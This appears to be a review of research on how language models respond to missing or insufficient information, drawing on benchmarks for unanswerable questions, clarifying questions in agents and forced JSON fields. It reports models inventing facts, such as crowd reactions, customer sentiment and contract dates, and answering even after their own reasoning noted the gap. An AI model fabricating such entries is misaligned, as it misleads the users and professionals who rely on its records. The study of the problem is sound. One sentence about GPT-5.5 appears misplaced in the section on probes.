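In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when they don't have the document a question is about. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, contains 220 questions and writing requests about the annual reports of US companies. The researchers either left out the report, as if an upload had failed, or supplied an irrelevant one. A response passed if the model declined to answer from the material.

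| Model | Passed with an irrelevant report | Passed with no report |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 95% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 22% |

Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, so that model's first place deserves some caution. Their results also show that testing models on complete inputs is not enough. Of the 24 models, o3-mini coped best with misspelled questions, incomplete questions and badly scanned reports, but it answered in 41% of the cases where it should have declined.

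All but one of the 24 models did worse with no report than with an irrelevant one. This seems to conflict with Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstained more without documents. The results probably differ because Kamble and colleagues kept the part of the prompt that introduces a report, so the prompt still implied that one was attached. With an irrelevant report, the model has text that clearly doesn't match the question.

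### A medical exam without the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to test how models handle missing clinical information, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They also asked each model how confident it was and compared this with its *token probability*, the probability it assigned to the letter of the option it chose.

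| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | not available |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 0.280 |

Llama's token probability was barely above 0.25, the value for each of four equally likely options, but its stated confidence was 97%. Anyone relying on the stated confidence would have been badly misled. For GPT-4o the two measures agreed, but both were high, so the token probability would have given little warning either.

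GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but it did so with a stated confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's mean confidence was 0.81 when the correct option was available, and removing that option lowered it somewhat.

The study has a serious weakness as a test of missing clinical information, because the text of each question stayed the same. Suppose a question describes a clear case of appendicitis and the researchers delete "appendicitis" from the options. The description still contains enough information to diagnose it, so "insufficient information" is also false, and a model that correctly identifies appendicitis has only false options to choose from. This might explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models with the full set of options, abstained less often than GPT-4o. A better test would delete the symptoms that point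 to appendicitis and keep all the diagnoses in the options.

In the study's second experiment, the researchers left the questions and options intact but added warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But nothing was missing, so accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of questions correctly without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

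### Failing to detect a gap or failing to report it

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not have detected the missing information, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The written reasoning of some models suggests the second. Fan and colleagues found that in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at the altered school problems, the reasoning included doubt about whether the problem was solvable, usually within the first few steps. The model abstained on only 16.5%. For s1.1, the figures were 100% and 16.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found more uncertainty in models' reasoning than in their final answers.

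A passing doubt is weak evidence that a model has noticed missing information, though, because reasoning models often question themselves even when nothing is missing. In Fan and colleagues' test, the models' reasoning on complete school problems also contained words such as "wait" and "maybe". When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, precision fell, meaning that a larger share of the counted abstentions were on answerable questions.

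Asking a model directly whether information is missing gives better evidence of whether it can recognise a gap. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficiency and one worked example. When its whole task was to judge whether the documents were sufficient, it was correct in 93% of 115 test cases. The same model abstained on only 18.6% of questions once it had documents. The two percentages come from different questions, so they are not strictly comparable.

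#### Reading answerability from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of detection inside a model. They record the numbers the model computes as it processes a question, and then train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from these numbers whether the question is answerable. If $h$ is the list of numbers and $\theta$ a list of learned weights, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable as

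$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe is deliberately simple, so that it has to rely on information the model has already computed rather than work out the answer itself.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained probes on three models, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. The probes could tell the two kinds apart even when the prompt did not mention that a question might be unanswerable. A probe trained on one dataset also worked on others, so it is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one set of questions. The models' lower-ranked candidate answers often included a reply that the question could not be answered.

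A hint in the prompt brought out much of this ability. When Slobodkin and colleagues added what to do with an unanswerable question to a prompt with no worked examples, the F1 score of one model, Flan-T5, for detecting such questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6 on a set of Google searches. With the same kind of prompt, the hint lowered the models' F1 score on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

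*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to five open reasoning models and unanswerable maths problems. The models abstained on 17–54% of the problems, although they were prompted to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Most of the probes were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. In some failures the model invented a missing number, such as a handling charge, and in others it identified the flaw in the question but kept reasoning until it reached its length limit.

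These probes may overstate how much the models detect on their own. Liu and colleagues took their readings while the models were writing out their reasoning, and the readings became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A late reading could therefore reflect a doubt the model had already written down. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. Many explanations were correct, but the request already implied that something was wrong with the question.

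Probes also cannot show that a model uses the information they find. To test this, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) takes the average activity for unanswerable questions and subtracts the average for answerable ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}$$

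Shifting a model's activity along the direction $v$ made it abstain. Using $v$ to detect unanswerable questions also worked better on new datasets than existing methods did, though a rival method was slightly more accurate on the dataset it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues used their probe to decide when to intervene during a model's reasoning and encourage it to abstain. For the smallest Llama-based model, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62.0% to 60.9%. The model could evidently have abstained on many more problems than it did. GPT-5.5 was likewise honest in prose but invented entries when fields were required. Together, these results are good evidence that many failures happen after a model has detected that it can't answer. Some may still be failures of detection, since the Llama-based model still didn't abstain on nearly 40% of the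 unanswerable problems.

#### When a plausible answer comes easily

Some gaps may be harder for models to detect because a plausible answer is easy to produce. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked models about 3,000 invented people, places and things, covering 15 types of fact. The right response was always to decline, but one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States.

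The researchers wanted to know why models invented some types of fact more readily than others. For each type, they used real examples to fit a single formula that converts a model's internal representation of a subject, $s$, into its representation of the answer, $o$:

$$\hat{o} = Ws + b$$

The better this formula worked on new real examples, the more often the model invented an answer for a fictional subject. It worked well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. The correlation was 0.58 to 0.84 in the four main models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 0.58 in a model with 123 billion.

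Lu and colleagues suggest that a general rule linking landmarks to countries lets a model name a country even when it knows nothing about the landmark. Their evidence is only a correlation, and part of it could arise simply because a few countries are good guesses for almost any landmark. If either explanation is right, models should invent stock entries such as "lungs clear" more often than entries with no usual value, such as the name of a referring doctor. None of these studies tested that prediction on clinical notes.

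### Results from newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. Usman's July 2026 experiment includes newer models and a condition in which they answer in ordinary prose. In one task, models are asked how people reacted to a social media post, but the input contains only counts of likes and replies. In another, they are asked about a complaint a customer made in a call that nobody transcribed.

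| Model | Invented the public's reaction (40 trials) | Invented the customer's complaint (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 handled a conspicuous gap almost perfectly, but Sonnet's results show that success on one kind of gap may not carry over to another. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage models more from making up an individual's words than from characterising a crowd. Alternatively, the gap in the customer's case may have been easier to see because the ticket stated that the call had not been transcribed. Nine smaller open-weight models invented the public's reaction in 65–100% of trials.

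### Answering a question and writing under a heading

Nearly all of these tests ask the model a direct question, to which "I don't know" is a normal reply. Some also offer the model a way to abstain, as Liu and colleagues did in their prompt and Tahermazandarani and colleagues did in their answer options. A heading such as "Examination" in a clinical note is not a question and includes no way to abstain, and the writer is expected to put something under it. A model that abstains reliably when questioned might therefore still invent findings in a note.

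FailSafeQA provides some evidence of this difference, because 17% of its items ask the model to write something, such as a blog post, instead of answering a question. When the report was missing or irrelevant, all 24 models were worse at declining these requests than at declining questions. GPT-4o's pass rate was 50% for questions and 25% for writing requests, and o3-mini's rates were 63% and 27%. The comparison is rough, since there were only about 37 writing requests and they did not ask for the same facts as the questions. A stricter test would remove one fact and ask for it once as a question and once as a section of a document.

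Kamble and colleagues suggest asking a question to get the facts before writing the text. An AI scribe could likewise check whether the transcript contains any examination findings before drafting the Objective section of the note.

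## Tests of whether models ask, assume or proceed when a request is underspecified

An underspecified request, such as one for a letter with no named recipient, differs from an unanswerable question because the user can supply what is missing. The model can therefore ask, but the user then has to stop and reply before getting the letter.

*ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, shows how differently models respond to a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about less important details first and took three turns to reach the sort order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

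### Choosing the right question

A useful question has to target the fact that would settle the matter. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems that lack a single fact. They distinguish underspecified problems from ambiguous ones, which have several readings that each lead to an answer. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now:

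$$y = x_0 - x_1, \quad x_1 = 1$$

The model should ask for $x_0$, the number she started with. More generally, it should ask for an unknown variable whose value would be enough to determine $y$. The models chose from a list of possible questions.

| Model | School maths | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
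| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

The maths problems had 3.5 variables on average, the logic puzzles 38, and the planning problems, which involved stacking blocks, 46. Weak reasoning does not fully explain the low scores. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, the model's accuracy at choosing which question to ask hardly changed.

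Models that were better at noticing that something was missing were only slightly better at identifying what it was, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.29. A separate test used planning problems, 41.8% of which lacked a fact, and allowed models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. Without written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" in 4.6% of cases, Gemini in 1.4% and GPT-4o in 0.7%.

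A long consultation also contains many facts, but a clinical note has headings that show what belongs in it, so a missing item may be easier to find in a note than in a logic puzzle.

### Function calls with a missing argument

Many products let a model call functions, which are operations that other software carries out, such as booking an appointment. The model supplies the values a function needs, called its arguments. If a doctor says "book Mrs Hall a follow-up" and the booking function requires a date, the model can ask for one, or make one up and book a real appointment.

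*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) includes 1,062 test requests that each leave out one argument required for a function call. A model could ask for the value, make the call anyway, say it was unable to help or answer directly. The Qwen and xLAM models and the researchers' own fine-tuned models asked more than half the time, but they often called the function with an invented value. The Llama models tended to make a call whatever the request. GPT-4o chose the right response for 61.3% of a sample of 300 requests, but asking was the right response for only a third of the sample, so its rate of asking on those requests could be higher or lower.

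Ross and colleagues suspect that the training data cause this behaviour, because public collections contain many examples of function calls and few of follow-up questions, which fits the imitation argument above. Their experiments show that training can also change the behaviour. When they added examples of asking and declining to the training data for a model with 8 billion parameters, its F1 score on the benchmark rose from 31.9 to 49.4, but its accuracy on ordinary calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training it instead on pairs of good and bad responses raised the F1 score to 52.4 and left accuracy on ordinary calls almost unchanged, at 62.5%.

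Newer models still differ widely in how well they handle requests that lack a required argument. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), six models scored between 0.50 and 0.91 on 34 such requests. Kimi scored 0.65 on them but 1.00 on requests that needed no function call, so a model can avoid unnecessary calls and still handle missing arguments badly.

### Coding agents given vague instructions

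Coding agents are models that read, edit and run software over many steps, so one wrong assumption can affect a lot of later work. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real reports of software problems, removing much of the detail. The agents could question a second model that had the full report, but they almost never did when the prompt did not mention questions.

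The researchers then gave agents either a shortened or a complete report and varied the instructions. The neutral prompt allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one described asking as critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asked about shortened / complete reports | Strong: asked about shortened / complete reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
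| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the shortened reports and few of the complete ones under both prompts. Llama asked more under the strong prompt, but it asked about nearly every report, shortened or complete, so its questions are weak evidence that it detected missing information. These rates count only questions asked in the first three turns.

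Getting answers to their questions helped every model. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user would not know. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary work, because real vague reports tend to keep more of the code and error messages that GPT-4o removed from the test reports.

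#### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become visible only after work begins. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. The table gives results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

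| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the coding tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask.

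These drops are steep because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved. Missed questions could therefore account for most of Opus 4.6's failures. Professional documents with several gaps have the same problem, since a letter with the right recipient but an invented date is still wrong.

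Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would have missed most of the gaps.

#### What answers add in newer models

The most recent of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions:

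| Model | No questions | Questions answered | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for Luna and 52% for GLM. Part of this benefit comes from how the jobs were set up. The software had to accept particular inputs and produce particular outputs, and some of those details were available only from the client, so a sensible guess could still fail.

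GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine, completing 67% of the jobs after asking questions. But the instructions required every agent to clarify important details, so these results do not measure how often the newest models would ask unprompted.

### Long tasks in which some gaps do not matter

A good agent should also recognise when it does not need to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks and ran agents on them several times. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed without the information, "divergent" if the results varied and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Of the 100 coding variants, 35 were benign.

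The next table shows the share of attempts in which each agent asked at least one question, and its success rates without and with a simulated user to answer questions. As before, success means at least one good result in three attempts.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: asked | Success without → with user | Coding tasks: asked | Success without → with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
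| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

The agents were sometimes right not to ask questions on coding tasks, because many of the gaps were benign and the code contained clues. But GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other agents and gained 22 percentage points, so the others probably missed useful questions. However, a language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

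GPT-5.2 asked readily in Pu and colleagues' test, while the later GPT-5.4 resolved few gaps by asking in Trinh and colleagues' test. The two tests differed in the kind of gap as well as the model. Pu and colleagues removed information from the request, so an agent could notice the gap at once, while many of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' test became apparent only as the agent worked.

Vague wording can be worse than an obvious omission. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when given phrases such as "the file", but sometimes noticed the gap when the detail was deleted entirely. A doctor who asks a scribe to "send the usual letter" might get the wrong letter more often than one who only says "send a letter".

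### Fifteen flawed legal texts

Most of these tests involve code or puzzles, but Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, had GPT-4o ask for missing information in legal drafting. They gave the model written requirements and 15 flawed texts, five each for a tenant's complaint, a sale contract and an employment contract. The model listed questions whose answers would fix the flaws. The researchers answered them, and the model then wrote a corrected text.

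| Document | Questions covered all missing elements | Corrected text met the requirements | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's complaint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sale contract | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment contract | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The employment contracts did badly because the model often changed wording that the template was supposed to fix.

The prompt instructed GPT-4o to ask about missing information, so the experiment does not show what it does by default. There were five texts of each type, so a single failure changes a result by 20 percentage points.

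The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had answered GPT-4o's questions before it wrote the final texts, so few gaps remained. They also counted only entirely new facts as invented. When a tenant wrote that a leak had ruined their computer, the model called the computer "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities", and the researchers did not count this as invented.

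The paper's sample sale contract contains a more serious addition. The seller wrote only that the buyer would pick up the car on 20 December 2024. The model did not ask for the sale date, and the contract gives 20 December as the date of both the sale and the agreement. Lauritsen and Westermann note that the model once failed to separate the sale date from the delivery date, but they do not count the result as an invented fact. It is a fabrication under the definition used here, because the input gives no sale date. A stricter experiment would leave one question unanswered and check whether the model marks the missing information.

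### Asking or stating an assumption

Asking for missing information produces large gains when someone answers, but Pu and colleagues point out that questions can interrupt and delay the user, and that too many of them can reduce trust. A model can also make an assumption and state it, for example by putting "I have addressed this to the patient's employer" above a draft letter. The user can then correct a wrong guess without first having to answer a question.

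Suppose the assumption has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong one costs $L$ if nobody notices it, and asking costs $c$. If the model states its assumption, the user notices an error with probability $d$ and corrects it at cost $r$. The expected costs are:

$$\text{silent assumption} = (1-p)L$$

$$\text{stated assumption} = (1-p)\,[\,d\,r + (1-d)L\,]$$

$$\text{question} = c$$

In an invented example based on the doctor's letter, an unnoticed error loses 60 minutes, correcting a noticed one takes 5, asking a question takes 2, and the model guesses the recipient correctly 90% of the time. A silent assumption then loses 6 minutes on average. A stated assumption loses about 1 minute if the doctor notices 90% of errors, which is less than asking takes, but about 5.5 minutes if the doctor notices only 10%. If the model guesses correctly only half the time, asking takes less time even when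 the doctor notices 90% of errors. Stating an assumption therefore works best when the guess is usually right and the reader is likely to check it.

None of the main benchmarks above measures this third option. *When2Call* has no category for a stated assumption, and tests that run the finished software score a wrong guess the same whether or not the agent disclosed that it was guessing. They can therefore show that asking is better than guessing silently, but not that it is better than stating an assumption and proceeding.

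Models can ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was available for questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, the number of questions fell from 241 with the available user to 124 with the executive. Being able to ask the user improved a measure of partial progress by 23.8 percentage points with the available user and 16.7 with the executive. This benefit fell proportionally less than the number of questions, so the remaining questions were more useful on average.

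The best time to ask also depends on the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) warns that if an agent asks too late, it may already have taken irreversible steps on a wrong assumption. In document work, that risk mostly arises when someone sends, signs or files the result. A scribe can usually finish the parts of a letter that the call supports, leave the recipient blank and put its question beside the draft.

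A model should leave a detail blank until someone supplies it if the detail records something that happened, such as a sale date or an examination finding. Labelling the detail as an assumption does not supply the missing evidence. The model can suggest a recipient or a tone, because these are choices and the doctor can accept the suggestion.

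## Experiments that change only the output form

Much of what models write goes into software that rejects records with empty fields. To find out whether required fields cause models to fabricate information, Usman tested thirteen models in the *PhantomFill* experiment, varying only the form of the answer.

The forms use JSON, a text format that gives every value a named field. A *schema* defines the fields, which of them are required and what each may contain. For example, it may limit a sentiment field to the values "positive", "negative" and "mixed".

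### One question in three forms

The main task is about public reaction to a social media post that comes with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. Usman generated 40 of these posts from templates, on subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting, and asked for the answer in three forms.

| Form of the answer | How a model can report missing evidence |
|---|---|
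| Two to four sentences of prose | In its own words |
| Schema with escape values | "Insufficient evidence" in closed lists, null in other fields |
| Schema with required fields | No permitted way |

Below is a simplified schema with required fields. The field names are from the experiment, and the permitted values are illustrative.

```json
{
  "required": ["sentiment", "main_themes", "representative_reaction"],
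  "properties": {
    "sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]},
    "main_themes": {"type": "array", "minItems": 3},
    "representative_reaction": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

A fabricated answer might look like this (the wording is made up):

```json
{
  "sentiment": "mixed",
  "main_themes": ["cost", "safety", "fairness"],
  "representative_reaction": "Sounds good, but who is going to pay for it?"
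}
```

Software would accept this as a complete record, although the model has not seen any replies. Because the replies are always missing, a program can score the JSON answers by counting any concrete value as invented. A language model had to judge the prose answers, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time. The first judge also scored answers about control posts, which came with three replies that all took the same side, and it never marked those answers as fabricated.

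### What the thirteen models did

The table shows the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which come from 53.

| Model | Prose | Escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
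| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that a form can cause fabrication. Its fabrication rate was much higher with required fields (95% confidence interval 91–100%) than in prose (0–13%), a difference too large to be due to chance.

The form mattered much less for most of the other models. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models were already close to 100% in prose, so they had little room to rise. The clearest exception is the smaller Gemma model, which rose from 65% to 100%.

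Escape values worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus. Usman states in the abstract that all nine open-weight models ignored them, but Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of trials when it had one. Haiku did about as badly with escape values as it did in prose, so they don't reliably prevent fabrication even in a leading company's model.

Haiku's 0% in the last column is due to refusals: in all 40 trials, it replied in prose that it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented a reaction in 7. A developer who counted only completed records would prefer GPT-5.5, which completed all 40, to Haiku, which completed none. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination that neither fabricated nor broke the form.

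### Results for individual fields

Usman also varied the form for the 20 support tickets with untranscribed calls. These tickets gave details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of earlier contacts. GPT-5.5 fabricated in every trial with required fields and in none with the other two forms. The three Claude models never fabricated, and Haiku and Sonnet refused in all 20 trials with required fields.

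When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly in 20 of 20 trials. The missing call, not the form itself, therefore caused the refusals.

The required form had three fields, and GPT-5.5 treated them very differently.

| Field | Type | Trials with an invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
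| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. The closed list did not allow such a disclaimer, so the model entered a sentiment such as "frustrated". Usman concludes that fabrication occurs mostly in fields that leave no place for a disclaimer, and recommends including an escape value in every required closed list.

That advice is sensible, but the three fields differ in content as well as type. A customer's mood is easier to guess than their exact words, especially on a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking for the sentiment in free text, or by offering a closed list for something the ticket gives no clue about, such as the customer's region.

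The field counts also contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", which it did in none of the 20 trials. A ticket counts toward the 100% fabrication rate if any field is invented, and in 17 of the 20 tickets the only invented field was the sentiment. Overall, GPT-5.5 invented 23 of the 60 field entries, or 38%.

Sentiment is a weak target for the main task too. A post with 12,400 likes probably pleased some readers, so "positive" is a guess with some basis. Presenting that guess as a summary of the replies is still fabrication, but it is milder than inventing a quote. An account number or date of birth would be a cleaner test, because the input would give no basis for any particular answer.

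### An instruction that stopped working

Developers often try to prevent fabrication by adding an instruction to the prompt. Usman tested one that told models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%.

With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. It reduced phi-4's fabrication from 100% to 0%, but phi-4 entered null in every field, which the form did not permit. The required fields did not lead Opus to fabricate, with or without the instruction.

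Each model had only ten trials, so a model that fabricated in all ten could still have a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%. The instruction may therefore have had a modest effect that the experiment missed. Even so, a team that tests such an instruction on prose answers and later switches to a required form could lose most of the instruction's protection without noticing.

### When software enforces the form

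In the experiments so far, the schema was only text in the prompt, so a model could ignore it, as Haiku did. With constrained decoding, a model can't reply outside the form. Before each token, the software removes every option that the format does not allow and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability is

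$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A$$

and zero for every other token.

Suppose a form has one field, for sentiment, and a model gives a 70% probability to a refusal in prose, 24% to "mixed" and 6% to "insufficient evidence". If the software rules out the refusal, "mixed" rises to 80% and "insufficient evidence" to 20%. The model would usually have refused, but now it usually invents a sentiment, even though the form allows "insufficient evidence". If the software always picks the most likely option, the model invents a sentiment every time.

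Usman tested five open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in 100% of trials with them. In the 200 trials with escape values, the models never used one for the sentiment, themes or quote. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, a fourth field that did not count toward the fabrication rate. In a typical case among those 12, the model labeled the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a made-up comment and then entered "insufficient evidence" for the controversy level.

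The counts do not support a claim about motives, such as Usman's argument that the models noticed the escape value and declined to use it where it would have meant giving up an answer. "Positive" may have been the likelier entry for sentiment, while the controversy level had no obvious default. All 12 uses came from two models, which is very little evidence. The probabilities that each model assigned to the permitted values would be more informative, because they would show whether the escape value was almost as likely as the chosen value or far less likely.

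This test did not include GPT-5.5 or any Claude model. Haiku's perfect 0% depended on replying in prose, which constrained decoding makes impossible, so the result may not hold in a product that enforces an output format.

#### An independent test with a "None" option

In the closest independent test, *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), three small Qwen3 models chose a software tool for a user's request. Lee listed ten tools in each prompt and told the model to answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee used each of the 200 requests twice, once with the right tool on the list and once without it.

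The models answered freely, with a stop after the first line, or under constrained decoding that allowed only the ten names and "None". The table shows how often they correctly answered "None" when the right tool was missing.

| Model and language | Free answer | One line only | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
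| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

Constrained decoding clearly reduced correct abstention in four of the six rows compared with free answers, and clearly increased it in none. This supports Usman's finding that a form can suppress abstention even when it includes an option to abstain. But the models still chose "None" in 36–64% of cases, whereas Usman's models never used the escape value for the fields that mattered. Lee's prompts for these cases contained two worked examples with the answer "None", which probably made the models more likely to choose it.

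The one-line condition reveals a second cause. With the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct abstention by 20 points, and restricting the answer to the list then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and constrained answers would have shown almost no effect. Most of the recovery came from making the output readable. Of the 698 responses that the restriction changed from wrong answers to correct abstentions, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

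Constrained decoding also improved the models' choice of tool by 10 to 63 points over free answers when the right tool was on the list. But it made them more likely to name a tool whether or not one fit, so they also made more errors when none did. A developer who tested only requests with a suitable tool would see a large improvement and miss these errors.

In an exploratory analysis, Lee compared the harm in each case with the probability the model had placed on forbidden first tokens. The two were unrelated when that probability was below about 48%, and above that the harm grew steeply. This pattern fits the rescaling in the formula above and requires no assumption about what the model was trying to do.

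#### Why earlier studies found small effects

Researchers had already measured how formats affect accuracy and found much smaller changes. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to requesting a format and little to enforcing it. Lee gives that study's average losses as 3.9 percentage points from the request and 1.6 from enforcement.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark in which models fill in forms from images, compared ordinary prompts with the structured-output modes that OpenAI and Google offer developers. All six models tested this way filled in fewer fields correctly in the structured mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

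These studies mainly used tasks that have an answer, so the form did not conflict with the correct response. When the honest response is that there is no evidence, a required field prevents the model from giving it. GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100% is therefore compatible with a small average loss of accuracy.

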